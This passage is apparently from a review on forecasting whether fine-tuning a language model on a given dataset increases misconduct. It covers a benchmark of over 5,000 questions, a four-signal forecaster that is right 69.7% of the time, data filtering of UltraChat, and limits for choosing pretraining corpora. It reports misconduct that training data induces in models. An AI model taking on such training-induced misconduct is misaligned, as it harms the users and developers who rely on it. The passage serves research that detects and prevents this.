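Developers could test fewer corpora if they could predict the bad ones by reading them. Chen, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of over 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of misconduct.

Language models were poor at this when simply asked. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%, on a test where guessing scores 50%. The researchers did better by combining four signals in a logistic regression:

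- how often this kind of misconduct appeared after other training runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, as judged by a language model that samples the data
- how strongly the dataset encourages any kind of misconduct
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way

This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on models stronger than any it had learned from. Misconduct increased in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate whether or not misconduct increases, then out of 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 increases and wrongly reject about 24 of the other 78 cases. The forecaster is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but too inaccurate to replace the tests.

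The researchers also used the signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misconduct, but in a more open-ended audit they showed little advantage over models trained on all the data.

The larger difficulty with using the forecaster to choose a pretraining corpus is that it predicts how a model will behave immediately after training, before any correction. It would probably give a low score to any corpus containing 4chan text, as the first criterion does, and so rule out the mixture that did best after correction. A developer could still use it to check fine-tuning data, or perhaps corrective text for the end of pretraining. Forecasting steerability would require results after correction for many corpora, and the largest direct test of toxic text so far covers six corpora.
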